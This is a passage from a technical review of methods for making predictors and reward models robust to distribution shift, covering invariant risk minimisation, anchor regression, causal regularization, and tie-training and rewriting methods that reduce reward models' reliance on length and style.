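Two other approaches are common in machine learning. Group distributionally robust optimisation minimises the error in the worst training environment. But it has no setting like γ, and Shen and colleagues point out that it can't protect against shifts larger than those in training. The other approach is to protect against every distribution within some distance of the training data. This tends to be too cautious, because it guards against shifts in directions that nobody has reason to expect.

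DRIG still requires the causal links between the observed variables to stay the same. It also assumes that one environment varies less than all the others, although Shen and colleagues show that a weaker condition is enough. Without data from deployment, the developer has to choose γ from knowledge of the field. A variant of DRIG uses unlabelled examples from the new environment to set γ and the importance of each training environment. That could be practical for reward models, because answers from a new setting are easier to collect than human judgements.

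*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) drops the causal assumptions. Its method uses two environments and only their second moments, the averages of the squares and products of the variables. The protected set contains every distribution whose second moments stay below the average of the two environments' moments plus γ/2 times a measure of the difference between them. The worst-case error within this set is again a penalised loss that the developer can compute. The links may differ between the two environments, and neither environment has to be free of shifts.

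Berarducci and colleagues stress that a robust model need not be causal. In one of their simulations, the second environment shifts the target directly, and the feature X₂ is an effect of the target. The causal weights are 1 on X₁ and 0 on X₂, but as γ grows the robust model's weights settle at 0.44 and −0.92. The robust model relies mainly on X₂ because the shift in the target changes X₂ but not X₁.

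### Tests on genes and patients

Shen and colleagues tested DRIG on data from human cells in which biologists had switched genes off or down. They predicted the activity of one gene from nine others, using 11,485 unperturbed cells and ten environments, each with one of the ten genes perturbed. The test environments had perturbations in other genes. As γ increased, the highest error across the test environments fell, then changed little once γ passed about 5. Anchor regression behaved similarly but generally did worse.

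However, they tested on the 50 environments, out of hundreds, in which least squares on the untouched cells had done worst. This shows how the methods perform under large shifts, but not how often large shifts happen. Berarducci and colleagues used the same source of data and tested on all 417 environments that they had not trained on. With the full training data, least squares had the lower error in about 75% of them, usually by a small margin. Their own method had a much lower error in a minority of the environments.

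When the researchers cut the training data to 100 cells from each environment, least squares won in only 22.8% of cases. Its estimates had become imprecise, and the penalty helped to stabilise them. So some of the benefit in small samples may come from steadier estimates rather than from protection against shift. They also sorted the test environments by their second moments, and by this rough classification more than half lay outside the protected set, where the guarantee does not apply.

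Shen and colleagues also predicted heart rates in intensive care, training on 784 patients from four US regions and testing on 67 from a Boston hospital. DRIG improved on least squares, but anchor regression did not. This is only modest evidence because the test included so few patients, all from one hospital.

### Bounding the link itself

In the length example, a fact check S = V + noise and a length P = kV + noise both measure an answer's value V, with k = 1 in training. The bounds on added shifts don't cover a change in k, but the example is simple enough to solve directly.

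Suppose the developer is confident that k will stay within d of 1, where d is at most 1. At the lowest allowed value, k = 1 − d, a model refitted for that value has an error of 1/(2 + 4(1 − d)²), and no model can have a lower one. No model's worst-case error over the range can therefore be lower than this. The refitted model achieves this limit because its error is no higher anywhere else in the range. The developer can therefore minimize worst-case error by training as if the link had already weakened as far as the bound allows.

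| Bound d | Best weights on S and P | Worst-case error | Error if k stays at 1 | Worst-case error of unrestricted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17, 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.25 | 0.24, 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| 0.75 | 0.44, 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.50, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

At d = 1 the link can vanish (k = 0), so the best weight on length is zero and the best model is the invariant one. The invariant model remains optimal for larger d, because k = 0 is still possible and no model can have an error below 0.50 there. Full invariance is therefore optimal even for bounded shifts, once the bound is large enough for the link to disappear.

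Below that point, some use of length always helps. At d = 0.75 the unrestricted model's worst-case error is higher than the invariant model's 0.50, so a developer choosing between those two would drop length. The bounded model has a lower worst-case error than either. If the link doesn't change, the bounded model's error is only 0.09 higher than the unrestricted model's, while the invariant model's is 0.33 higher.

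Bounds on added shifts work differently. Suppose k stays at 1 but all answers may become longer or shorter by up to 0.87, the amount at which the unrestricted and invariant models have the same worst-case error, 0.50. The best model is then S/3 + P/3, with a worst-case error of 0.33. A larger bound reduces the weight on length further, but no finite bound takes it to zero. The same weights are best if, instead of a shift, the noise variance of length may rise from 1/4 to as much as 1. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that protection against this kind of measurement error amounts to ridge regression, a standard method that penalises large weights.

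Protecting a model against one shift can make it more vulnerable to another. The bounded model for d = 0.5 gives the fact check twice as much weight as the unrestricted model. If the noise variance of the fact check rises from 1 to 4 and k stays at 1, the bounded model's error rises from 0.22 to 0.56, while the unrestricted model's error rises to only 0.25.

The chosen bound may turn out to be wrong, and whether anyone can know the right one for an advanced AI system is a separate question. The model for d = 0.5 does better than the invariant model until k falls to about 0.21, which is some way past its bound. Its error is 0.67 if the link vanishes and 2.00 if the link reverses.

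The method of Berarducci and colleagues can protect against a weakening link without a stated d if the link already differs between two training sources. Suppose k is 1 in one source and 0.5 in the other. Least squares on the combined data gives S a weight of 0.26 and P a weight of 0.63, while their formula with γ = 5 gives 0.56 and 0.22. Compared with least squares, their formula lowers the error from 0.71 to 0.52 if the link vanishes in deployment and from 2.04 to 0.77 if it reverses, but raises it from 0.18 to 0.37 if k stays at 1.

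A very large γ would be a mistake here, though. As γ grows, the weights approach 1 on S and 0 on P, which gives an error of 1.00 in both sources, twice that of the invariant model. Berarducci and colleagues choose γ by cross-validation, testing each candidate on training examples held back from the fit. Their criterion rewards stability between the two environments rather than accuracy, so with plenty of data it would select the largest candidate in this example.

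## What does full invariance require, and can it be found from data?

A developer who has no trustworthy bound on the shift may want a model that predicts equally well however much the unstable mechanisms change. Dropping every suspicious feature is a crude way to get one, because whether a feature is safe depends on how it connects to the target and on which other features the model uses.

### Reading stability off a causal graph

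Subbaswamy and colleagues start from a causal graph and mark as unstable every arrow whose mechanism may change. They prove that a model predicting the target from a chosen set of features is stable if two conditions hold:

1. No active path that contains an unstable arrow connects the features to the target.
2. The mechanism that produces the target does not change.

A path is a chain of arrows, which can point in either direction. It is active if it carries a statistical association after conditioning on the model's features. In the length example, one path runs from length back to the writer, then through quality to the annotator's judgement. The arrow from writer to length is unstable, so a model that uses length fails the first condition. A model that uses a fact check passes, because the fact check connects to judgement only through quality.

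The researchers describe three ways to cut an unstable path. The simplest is conditioning, which uses some recorded features as they are and leaves out the others. It can discard a lot of useful information. In the chest X-ray graph, the unrecorded hospital department links the disease to the style of the image. Using either the style or the image, which carries the style, as a feature activates the path through the department. The only stable conditional model therefore ignores both and predicts the overall rate of pneumonia for every patient.

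Intervening keeps more information. The model estimates how likely pneumonia would be, given the image, if somebody had set the style without regard to the department. This removes the unstable arrow into style, and the model can still use what the image shows of the lungs. But intervening on a variable removes every arrow into it, including any stable ones.

A developer can use counterfactuals to remove a single arrow, by computing the value a feature would have had if one of its causes had been different and using that value in place of the observed one. In the researchers' simulation, this meant subtracting the effect of X from Z.

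Any stable conditional model can be rewritten as an interventional one, and any stable interventional model as a counterfactual one. A developer who finds no stable conditional model may therefore still find a stable interventional or counterfactual one. But while training data always allow a developer to fit a conditional model, they may not determine the other two kinds. Counterfactuals also require assumptions about the form of the equations. All of this presupposes a graph, which few developers have for something as complicated as a written answer.

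### Searching without a graph

If the training data come from several environments, a developer can look for relations that are the same in all of them. Invariant causal prediction, which Bühlmann reviews, tests every subset of the features to see whether the distribution of the target given those features is the same in every training environment. It returns only the features that appear in every subset that passed.

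With tests at the 5% level, there is at least a 95% chance that every feature the procedure returns is a direct cause of the target, provided that the environments don't change the target's own mechanism and no hidden variable affects both the features and the target. But the procedure often returns few features or none. If the environments are identical, every subset passes, including the empty one, so it returns nothing. It also returns nothing if the fact check and the number of citations each pass alone, because no feature then appears in every passing subset. With 20 features there are over a million subsets, although an algorithm can sometimes avoid testing them all.

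This approach also needs a list of meaningful features, which text and images don't come with. In 2019, Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) for such data. IRM considers only representations (new features computed from the raw input) on which the same predictor is optimal in every training environment, and among these it picks the one with the lowest average training error. It should reject a representation that includes length if the best weight on length differs between environments.

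Checking this condition means solving one optimisation problem inside another, so the practical version of IRM replaces it with a penalty:

penalised loss = sum over environments of [error + λ × (slope)²]

The slope is the rate at which an environment's error changes when the developer multiplies all the predictions by a number slightly above 1. A slope of zero means no small rescaling would reduce the error. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training, and a very large λ forces every slope to zero.

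*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that a zero slope is a much weaker requirement than invariance. In its example, the target and two features each take the value +1 or −1. Feature 1 disagrees with the target 10% of the time in every environment. Feature 2 disagrees 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other, and 90% in the test environment, where its link to the target is reversed. The table shows the weights each method gives the two features and the method's loss, which is half the squared error.

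| | Weights on features 1 and 2 | Loss at 20% | Loss at 25% | Loss at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.69, 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80, 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM, very large λ | 0.63, 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Practical IRM relies on the unstable feature more than ordinary training does, and it has the highest loss after the reversal. Its predictor still has a slope of zero in every environment of this kind, because its errors cancel. After the reversal, for instance, the target averages 0 when the two features agree, but the model predicts 0.96 or −0.96. When they disagree, the model should predict about 0.98 in the direction of feature 1, but it predicts only 0.29. Rescaling all the predictions together doesn't help, because they are much too far from zero in the first case and much too close to it in the second.

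Adding any number of environments in which feature 2 disagrees less than 28% of the time does not solve this, because practical IRM still chooses the same predictor. It finds the invariant predictor only if feature 2 disagrees between 29% and 71% of the time on average, so feature 2 must already be a fairly poor guide in training.

Practical IRM does find the invariant predictor when feature 1 disagrees 25% of the time and feature 2 only 10% and 20%. Its loss after the reversal is 0.375, against 0.985 for ordinary training. Kamath and colleagues reproduced both cases with neural networks trained on coloured images of handwritten digits. Practical IRM clearly beat ordinary training in the favourable case, and the two performed about equally in the other.

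Sampling noise is a further difficulty, since relations are never exactly equal in real datasets. In an example with three environments, changing the disagreement rates by at most half a percentage point left the strict zero-slope method with a predictor that always outputs 0. A moderate λ tolerates some noise, but there was no principled way to choose it.

### How many environments are enough?

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) work out how many training environments IRM needs. In their model, each example has invariant features, whose relation to the label never changes, and environmental features, whose relation to the label differs between environments. The developer sees only a mixture of the two. If the mixture is linear and the features are normally distributed, exact IRM recovers the best invariant predictor if and only if there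 are more training environments than environmental features.

For example, suppose the environmental features are length and the number of headings. In one source, good answers score 2 points above average on length and 1 point above on headings. In the other, they score 1 point above average on length and 2 on headings. Neither feature is invariant, but their sum is 3 points above average in both sources, so if the noise is also the same, a predictor based on the sum is optimal in both. IRM therefore treats the sum as invariant and uses it rather than leaving style out, because that lowers the training error. If good answers in a third source scored 2 points above average on both features, the sum would be 4 points above average there, so it would no longer be invariant. Each new environment rules out one such combination.

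Written answers can differ in hundreds of ways unrelated to quality, while a developer may have only a handful of labelled sources, so by this count IRM would usually fail. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that with too few environments, a predictor that uses only environmental features can have lower training error than the best invariant predictor. Outside their linear model, even having enough environments doesn't guarantee success. In an example by Kamath and colleagues with two environments and one environmental feature, practical IRM fails although exact IRM succeeds.

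For non-linear mixtures, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that looks invariant in training but isn't. They draw a ball around the typical environmental features of each training environment. The predictor uses only the invariant features inside the balls and all the features outside them. Nearly all the training examples lie inside the balls, so the IRM penalty is tiny, and it shrinks exponentially as the number of environmental features grows. In an environment far enough from all the training ones, nearly every example lies outside the balls, so the predictor behaves like an ordinarily trained model. If the links between environmental features and labels have also reversed strongly enough, it can be wrong more than 97% of the time.

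This proves that the IRM objective allows such a predictor, but not that training a neural network would produce one, and the earlier experiments with planted text shortcuts found large gains from IRM when the shortcut was inverted. Still, the theorem means that IRM has no guarantee in the cases where a developer would want one. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that if the training environments covered the possible ones, ordinary training or minimising the error in the worst training environment could be expected to do just as well. They extend their results to several alternatives to IRM, including one that penalises differences in error between environments.

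Kamath and colleagues give conditions under which an invariance seen in training also holds in other environments. Suppose the data take finitely many values, and their probabilities vary so smoothly with an underlying parameter of the environment that knowing them on any small part of its range determines the rest. Then almost any two environments are enough to find the exact invariances. If the probabilities are only continuous, even infinitely many environments from one quarter of the parameter's range may not be enough. A developer can't tell from training data alone which case applies.

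Binkyte and colleagues accept much of this in their more recent position paper. They cite the result on the number of environments as a reason to build benchmarks with many environments, and warn that if every training environment shares the same confounding, these methods may learn a stable but spurious correlation. For a reward model, that could happen if all the annotators worked from the same guidelines and shared a preference for confident prose.

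### Causal models and hidden causes

Even a developer who knew the true causal model would have a guarantee only against certain shifts. Rothenhäusler and colleagues explain that causal weights minimise the worst-case error over all interventions on the features, but not over interventions on the target or on hidden causes. In one of their examples, a hidden cause shifts and the true causal coefficient does worse than every alternative they compare, whatever the size of the shift.

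A small change to the worked example of anchor regression, the method that trains for shifts up to a chosen size, gives the same pattern. Let the anchor A now move the hidden variable H instead of the feature X:

H = A + noise

X = H + noise

Y = X + 2H + noise

All the noise terms have variance 1, and the causal coefficient of X is still 1. In deployment, an outside force adds t to H, so H = t + noise. A model that predicts Y as bX then has a squared error of (3 − b)²(1 + t²) + (1 − b)² + 1. In training, least squares gives b = 7/3 and anchor regression with γ = 5 gives b = 19/7.

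| Shift t in the hidden cause | Least squares | Anchor regression, γ = 5 | Causal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 3.67 | 4.10 | 9.00 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 4.35 | 21.00 |
| 3 | 7.22 | 4.76 | 41.00 |

The causal model includes the effect of X on Y but omits the 2H term. Because X rises with H, a model with a coefficient near 3 uses X as a proxy for H. As γ grows, the anchor regression coefficient moves towards 3 and away from the causal value. When the shifts acted on X, only the causal model's error stayed the same.

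### When people's preferences change

For reward models, the most troublesome shift may be in the target itself, because people want different things from an answer and one person's preferences may change over time. Such a shift violates the second condition of Subbaswamy and colleagues, and no choice of features can compensate for it.

Suppose researchers and people reading on their phones both give accuracy a weight of 2, but researchers give detail a weight of +1 and phone readers give it −1. (The numbers are invented, and detail has a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and no correlation with accuracy.) A model that uses only accuracy has a squared error of 1 in both groups, so it looks perfectly invariant. In a new group that gives detail a weight of 3, its error is 9. The error was the same in the two training groups only because their weights on detail were the same size.

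If the developer records who is reading, the model can learn each group's weights and predict both groups' judgements without error. The changing mechanism becomes a fixed one with the reader as an extra input. This works only for the kinds of reader in the training data, not for tastes nobody has yet expressed. Similarly, treating each year's judgements as a separate environment can reveal which preferences have lasted, but not that they will last another year.

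Some changes are harmless, such as everyone marking more strictly by the same amount, which leaves comparisons between two answers to the same question unchanged. Anchor regression can give partial protection if judgements have already shifted between the training sources, but not against a change in the weights people give to different features.

A developer could instead treat quality as the target and annotators' judgements as noisy evidence of it. That helps if annotators make different mistakes about the same thing. If they value different things, the developer has to decide whose values count, which a test for invariance won't determine.

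### What a robust agent must know

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, assume that an agent already has low regret under many shifts and ask what it must have learned. Regret is measured in expected utility rather than prediction error. The shifts are all local interventions, which change a variable without reference to the others (for example by fixing its value or adding a constant), and all random mixtures of them. The agent is told which shift has occurred.

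Their first theorem concerns agents that choose optimally after every such shift. For almost all decision problems of the kind they study, an observer can use the agent's choices to reconstruct the full causal model of everything that influences its utility, including variables the agent never observes. The proof works by finding the mixtures at which the agent's choice changes.

Suppose an agent gains 1 for accepting a good answer, loses 1 for accepting a bad one, and gets 0 for rejecting. It should accept whenever the answer has more than a 0.5 chance of being good. The agent knows that an answer is genuine with probability q, and that otherwise somebody has swapped it for a bad one. If it accepts whenever q is above 0.625, it must believe that a genuine answer is good with probability 0.8, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. An observer can repeat this test after somebody has forced every answer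 to 600 words. If the agent still starts accepting at 0.625, it believes that length has no effect on quality.

The second theorem allows for some regret. The observer then recovers an approximate model, which may miss weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. Conversely, the third theorem shows that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find low-regret policies under these shifts, for any utility that depends on the variables in the model.

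The assumptions are demanding. The agent must handle interventions on every variable, although Richens and Everitt expect that a narrower range of shifts would still reveal part of the causal model. The agent's decision also must not affect the variables that determine its utility. This covers prediction but excludes most agents that act in the world, though they think the restriction mainly simplifies the proofs. *General agents contain world models* (2025) describes their result as similar to its own first theorem, but also shows that an optimal agent concerned only with immediate outcomes need not learn how its actions change the state of the world. The theorems also assume a known, fixed utility function, so they don't show that a robust agent has the right goal.

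The theorems also support full invariance less than they may seem to. As the length example showed, an invariant model can have high regret because it does not adapt. An agent that has low regret after every known shift has to use length differently each time. Richens and Everitt point out that such adaptation involves a hidden causal discovery problem, because data from a single environment generally can't show whether a feature causes the target or the target causes the feature.

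Binkyte and colleagues cite this result to argue that causality resolves the conflict between robustness and accuracy. They want developers to judge a model by its accuracy under interventions instead of its accuracy in training, which a model can improve by using any correlation, including those that later break. They illustrate the argument with simulated data on hospital readmissions, with one hospital held out for testing. A model with access to the causal graph did best on fairness, privacy and explainability, but a method with only partial causal knowledge, trained across many environments, did better in the held-out hospital. They call this a proof of concept, since all the data came from one simulated system, and acknowledge that a wrong graph can lead to the wrong invariances.

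Causal knowledge can prevent needless losses, as in the X-ray example. But judging a model by its accuracy under interventions does not restore the accuracy it gives up under training conditions.

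## How much do reward models rely on unstable features, and what does removing them cost?

The numbers in the length example were invented. For real reward models, researchers have to measure how heavily the models rely on unstable features and how much accuracy they lose when those features are removed.

One way to measure a reward model's reliance on unstable features is to edit the surface of answers and check whether the model still ranks them correctly. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports this test for a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 preference pairs. The model correctly ranked 81.2% of the answer pairs in RewardBench, a standard test. Accuracy fell to 60.0% on the same kind of pairs after edits from another benchmark, reWordBench, which include adding quotation marks, putting spaces around punctuation,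 paraphrasing, and appending a random web address. Guessing would give 50%.

Errors in the reward model don't explain all of that drop, because some edits, such as deleting a word, can change the meaning. Srivastava and colleagues also had to rebuild reWordBench from its published description. Still, most of the edits should not affect which answer is better.

### Where the weight on length comes from

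Moya and colleagues explain how ordinary preference training can produce this reliance. They describe each answer by a list of features, φ. Some features are causal, meaning they determine how good the answer is, and the others, such as length, are spurious. The policy is log-linear, meaning its probability of giving an answer is proportional to exp(θ · φ), where θ is a list of weights.

The analysis covers Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. For a log-linear policy, DPO is the same kind of logistic regression that fits a Bradley–Terry reward model, so the analysis applies to both.

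As long as score differences stay small, training on unlimited data settles on the weights that solve

Σθ = (2/β) μ.

Here μ is the average amount by which winners exceed losers on each feature, Σ is the matrix of average products of those differences, and θ is the change from the starting weights. β controls how closely DPO keeps the policy to its starting point, and equals 1 for a Bradley–Terry reward model.

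Take one causal feature, quality, and one spurious feature, length. Scale both so that the average squared difference within a pair is 1, let ρ be the average product of the two differences, and set β = 1. The solution is then

weight on length = 2 (lead in length − ρ × lead in quality) / (1 − ρ²),

and the weight on quality is the same with the two leads swapped. In this invented example, the winners' average lead in quality is always 0.15.

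| Situation | ρ | Winners' lead in length | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winners are longer, but length is unrelated to quality | 0 | 0.075 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Length goes with quality, but winners are no longer than losers | 0.5 | 0 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Length goes with quality, and winners are somewhat longer | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Length goes with quality, and winners are much longer | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

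Moya and colleagues call the effect in the top row mean bias. Winners are longer on average, so training rewards length from the first step. They call the effect in the next row correlation leakage. Winners and losers have the same average length, but length is correlated with quality, so some of the weight meant for quality ends up on length. The leaked weight can be negative, as it is here, so the model penalises length.

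By their theorem, the weight on length is "generically" nonzero if either effect is present, which allows exceptions. The row with a weight of 0 is a plausible exception. If longer answers win only because they are better, and length rises in proportion to quality, then the winners' lead in length is exactly ρ times their lead in quality, and the two effects cancel.

So correct preference data does not always produce a length bias. The cancellation fails if the relation between length and quality is curved, or if the model has only imperfect signs of quality, as is usual. It also fails if annotators like length for its own sake, which the researchers' invariance assumption excludes.

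### Which shifts do harm

Once the weight is there, Moya and colleagues split the model's shortfall in deployment into two parts:

- the gap between the best model for deployment and the model that unlimited training data would produce
- the gap between that model and the one the developer actually gets from a finite sample

More data from the training conditions shrinks the sampling gap roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pairs, but it doesn't shrink the other gap. In a simulation where the spurious link reversed after training, raising the number of pairs from 200 to 50,000 slightly improved accuracy under training conditions, while accuracy after the reversal stayed just below chance.

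A shift isn't always harmful, though. To first order, the training objective changes by β/2 times the weight on length times the change in the winners' lead in length. The model in the last row of the table has weights of 0.20 and 0.20, and under training conditions it scores the better answer 0.06 higher than the worse one on average. If better answers are instead 0.15 shorter than worse ones, that margin falls to 0. If they are 0.30 longer, it rises to 0.09, so the shift helps. For the model with a weight of −0.20 on length, a shift is harmful when better answers get longer relative to worse ones.

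In the earlier example, squared error increased when a link became too strong, because the model overestimated long answers. Ranking is less sensitive to this, since a model can greatly overestimate a long answer and still rank the right one first.

Moya and colleagues describe a harmful case involving hedging. Safe answers tend to hedge, so a model may learn to treat hedging as a sign of safety. If people then write unsafe answers that hedge even more, the model will rate them as safe.

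### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose a remedy that changes only the training data. The developer collects pairs of equally good answers that differ in their spurious features, randomly labels one answer in each pair as the winner, and adds these pairs to the ordinary ones.

Random labels push a reward model toward giving equally good answers equal scores. Suppose a long answer and a short one are equally good, but the model scores the long one 1 point higher. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the long answer then has a 73% chance of winning. A label favoring the long answer raises its lead with a strength of only 0.27, because the model already predicted that result, while a label favoring the short one lowers the lead with a strength of 0.73. With equal numbers of both labels, the lead shrinks to zero. Since the two answers don't differ in quality, training can only reduce the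 lead by reducing the weight on length.

If the ties vary equally in all spurious directions, and so do the ordinary pairs, the spurious weights shrink to at most

α / (α + (1 − α) r)

of their former size. α is the share of ordinary pairs in the data, and r is the variance of the spurious differences within ties divided by their variance within ordinary pairs. With r = 5, replacing 10% of the data with ties leaves at most 64% of the weight. With 30% ties the limit is 32%, and with 50% it is 17%.

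The weight on quality also changes. The table shows the effect of 30% ties, with r = 5, on the model that had weights of 0.20 and 0.20, and compares that model with one that is given only quality.

| Model | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Average lead of the better answer in training | Average lead after length reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.060 | 0 |
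| 30% ties | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.049 | 0.033 |
| Quality only | 0.30 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

The ties restore most of the weight that quality had lost to length. In Moya and colleagues' simulations, which had five causal and five spurious features, adding ties likewise moved the causal weights about 80% of the way towards the values they would have had without spurious features.

The theorem guarantees that ties reduce the effect of any shift in a single spurious feature. When there are several, it guarantees only that the effect won't exceed the worst case possible before ties were added, so a particular shift could still do more harm than it would have without them. The theorem also requires a regularity condition and small score differences.

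Tie training depends on annotators correctly judging that two answers are equally good. Suppose the annotators judge like the invented reward model that gave 2 points for correct facts and half a point for every hundred words. They will call a correct answer of 100 words and a wrong one of 500 words a tie, since each gets 2.5 points. Training on this tie teaches the model to score the two equally, which preserves the half point per hundred words. Tie training removes the weight the model puts on length beyond what the annotators give it, but not the annotators' own preference for length.

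Moya and colleagues suggest several ways to make ties. If the developer knows the spurious feature, they can edit it directly. If they have only a list of suspects, such as verbosity and formatting, they can rewrite answers to vary each one without changing the content. If they have no suspects, they can pair answers across different prompts. The ties don't need to be exact, as long as the difference in quality is small compared with the spurious differences. Producing good ties automatically remains an open problem.

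### Tests on a neural network and a small language model

The theory assumes a model that is linear in known features, so Moya and colleagues also tested networks that have to find the features themselves. In one experiment, each item had a hidden quality, and ten causal features, ten spurious features and one much less noisy shortcut all depended on it. A fixed random network scrambled these features, and a second network learned preferences from its output.

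When the researchers reversed the spurious links, the trained network chose the better item only about 25% of the time. Enlarging the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs did not help. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy after the reversal rose to about 70%, with no loss under training conditions. The ties made little visible difference when the training set was small.

The network was still far from invariant. It had been about 70 percentage points more accurate on pairs where the spurious features agreed with quality than on pairs where they disagreed, and the ties only cut this gap to about 45 points. The experiment was also severe, because the extra shortcut was such a clean sign of quality that any model would have had good reason to use it.

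In the language model test, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, read descriptions of two hotels and had to recommend one. Price, distance, star rating and relevant amenities determined which hotel was better. Seven other attributes, including street number, building age and lobby size, did not affect quality but had a 0.99 correlation with it in training. The researchers trained the model on 5,000 pairs and tested it on 2,000 pairs for each condition.

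| Training data | Same link as in training | Link removed | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% ties whose spurious features follow the small differences in quality | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% ties whose spurious features differ as much as possible, in a random direction | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Both kinds of tie add the same amount of data, so extra data alone doesn't explain the improvement after the reversal. In a separate series of runs, 10% ties raised accuracy after the reversal by 11.4 points, about half of the total gain from 50% ties.

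The table's 74% accuracy for ordinary training with the link removed is lower than the accuracy on either half of the same test (74.5% on pairs where the first hotel was better and 77.8% on pairs where the second was). An average can't be lower than both of its parts, so at least one of these numbers is probably wrong.

The ties did not reduce ordinary accuracy here, but this benchmark could hardly have shown a reduction. The description contained everything that made a hotel better, and the labels followed from it without error, so a model that read it properly would gain nothing from the street number. In the length example, dropping the proxy hurt performance a lot because the reward model had no other way to get the same information.

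### Rewriting answers along causal lines

Srivastava and colleagues tested their method, Crome, on less artificial data. It uses a language model to create extra training pairs as follows:

1. The language model names the attributes that make an answer good, such as accuracy and relevance. The researchers used five.
2. It rewrites an answer so that one attribute gets better or worse and the rest stays as similar as possible. The better version becomes the winner of a new pair.
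3. The developer takes two answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. Both answers are now useless, so the pair becomes a tie.
4. The developer keeps only the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure, and trains on these together with the original data.

The unrelated questions serve the same purpose as the ties of Moya and colleagues. Two answers about tax law are equally bad answers to a question about gardening, so any difference in their scores must come from features like length and tone. This method doesn't require listing the spurious features in advance. However, training on the ties teaches the reward model to ignore these features only in off-topic answers. A flexible model could learn to recognize such answers, score them all alike, and still reward length in on-topic answers.

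The results suggest that this account is incomplete, because every version of Crome with some kind of tie was more robust than the version with only the rewritten winners and losers. The table compares Crome with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds pairs built from answers to other questions. All three use the open model Gemma-2-9B and choose directly between two answers.

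| Reward model | Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |

Crome lost about half a point on data like its training data and gained 12.7 points on the edited answers. With models trained to score each answer separately, Crome lost 0.6 points and gained 8.3. The losses are about as large as the differences between repeated training runs of the ordinary model on RewardBench, so they may not be real. RRM was slightly more accurate than the ordinary model on every test, so it offered some robustness with no measured loss of accuracy.

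If deployment will resemble either UltraFeedback or reWordBench, applying the earlier L/(L + G) rule to these figures gives a rough estimate that Crome is worth using when the chance of resembling reWordBench is above about 4%, or 7% with separate scores.

Most of Crome's advantage over RRM was in safety and reasoning. On the difficult chat questions in RewardBench, it was 3.3 points less accurate than RRM when scoring each answer separately, and 3.1 points less accurate when choosing between two answers with another base model, Qwen2.5-7B. The quality of the rewriting also matters. When the open model Gemma-3-27B wrote the new pairs instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash, accuracy on reWordBench fell from 72.7% to 67.9%, still ahead of RRM.

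The table also shows that a developer learns little from held-out data. The three models' scores differ by at most 1.2 points on UltraFeedback but by up to 12.7 points on reWordBench. A developer who picked the model with the best held-out accuracy would have chosen RRM over Crome.

### Penalising features on a list

Another approach is to name the suspicious features and penalise the reward model for using them. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) do this with PRISM, introduced in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*. They measure each answer's length and variety of vocabulary with simple rules, and ask GPT-4o to rate qualities such as sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user). PRISM then changes ordinary Bradley–Terry training in two ways.

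PRISM trains the reward model to give a larger score difference between answers that are alike on the listed features, so that the model learns more from pairs it can't tell apart by length or flattery. At the paper's settings the effect is small, strengthening the training signal by at most about 5% when the model scores two such answers equally. PRISM also penalises any correlation between the reward and each listed feature within a batch of answers.

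On RewardBench, PRISM scored 87.8%, compared with 84.7% for an ordinary reward model built on the same base model, Llama-3 8B. It gained 3.2 points on difficult chat questions, 3.3 on safety and 6.7 on reasoning, and lost 0.7 on ordinary chat. The drop on ordinary chat is the closest thing to a drawback in the main results, which do not include accuracy on held-out pairs from the training datasets.

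Ye and colleagues also measured how strongly rewards correlated with length, tone and sycophancy on RM-Bench, a test with subtle differences in content and style. The ordinary model's rewards correlated strongly with length and noticeably with tone and sycophancy. PRISM's correlations with all three were close to zero.

Making a reward model invariant to a feature can be very different from making its scores uncorrelated with that feature. In the length example, the invariant model uses only the fact check, S, but its scores have a correlation of 0.63 with length, P, because better answers are both longer and more likely to pass the check. To bring that correlation to zero, a model has to subtract a multiple of length from the fact check. The best model that does so predicts (S − 0.8P)/6, and its squared error is 0.97, almost twice the invariant model's and barely better than always guessing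 the average.

Forcing the correlation to zero can therefore do far more damage than invariance does. It makes sense on test data where length is unrelated to quality, but not on data where longer answers are better. PRISM applies only a mild penalty, so it should do less damage. The choice of features to list raises a similar problem. The list includes creativity and helpfulness, but people presumably want a reward model to favour helpful answers.

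PRISM ranked only 46.9% of pairs correctly, worse than guessing, on the hardest of RM-Bench's three levels. Five of the twelve other reward models compared did better, the best at 53.0%, although they had different training data. So a reward model can have almost no correlation with three known shortcuts and still fail on pairs designed to mislead it.

### Is the cost small, or does it only look small?

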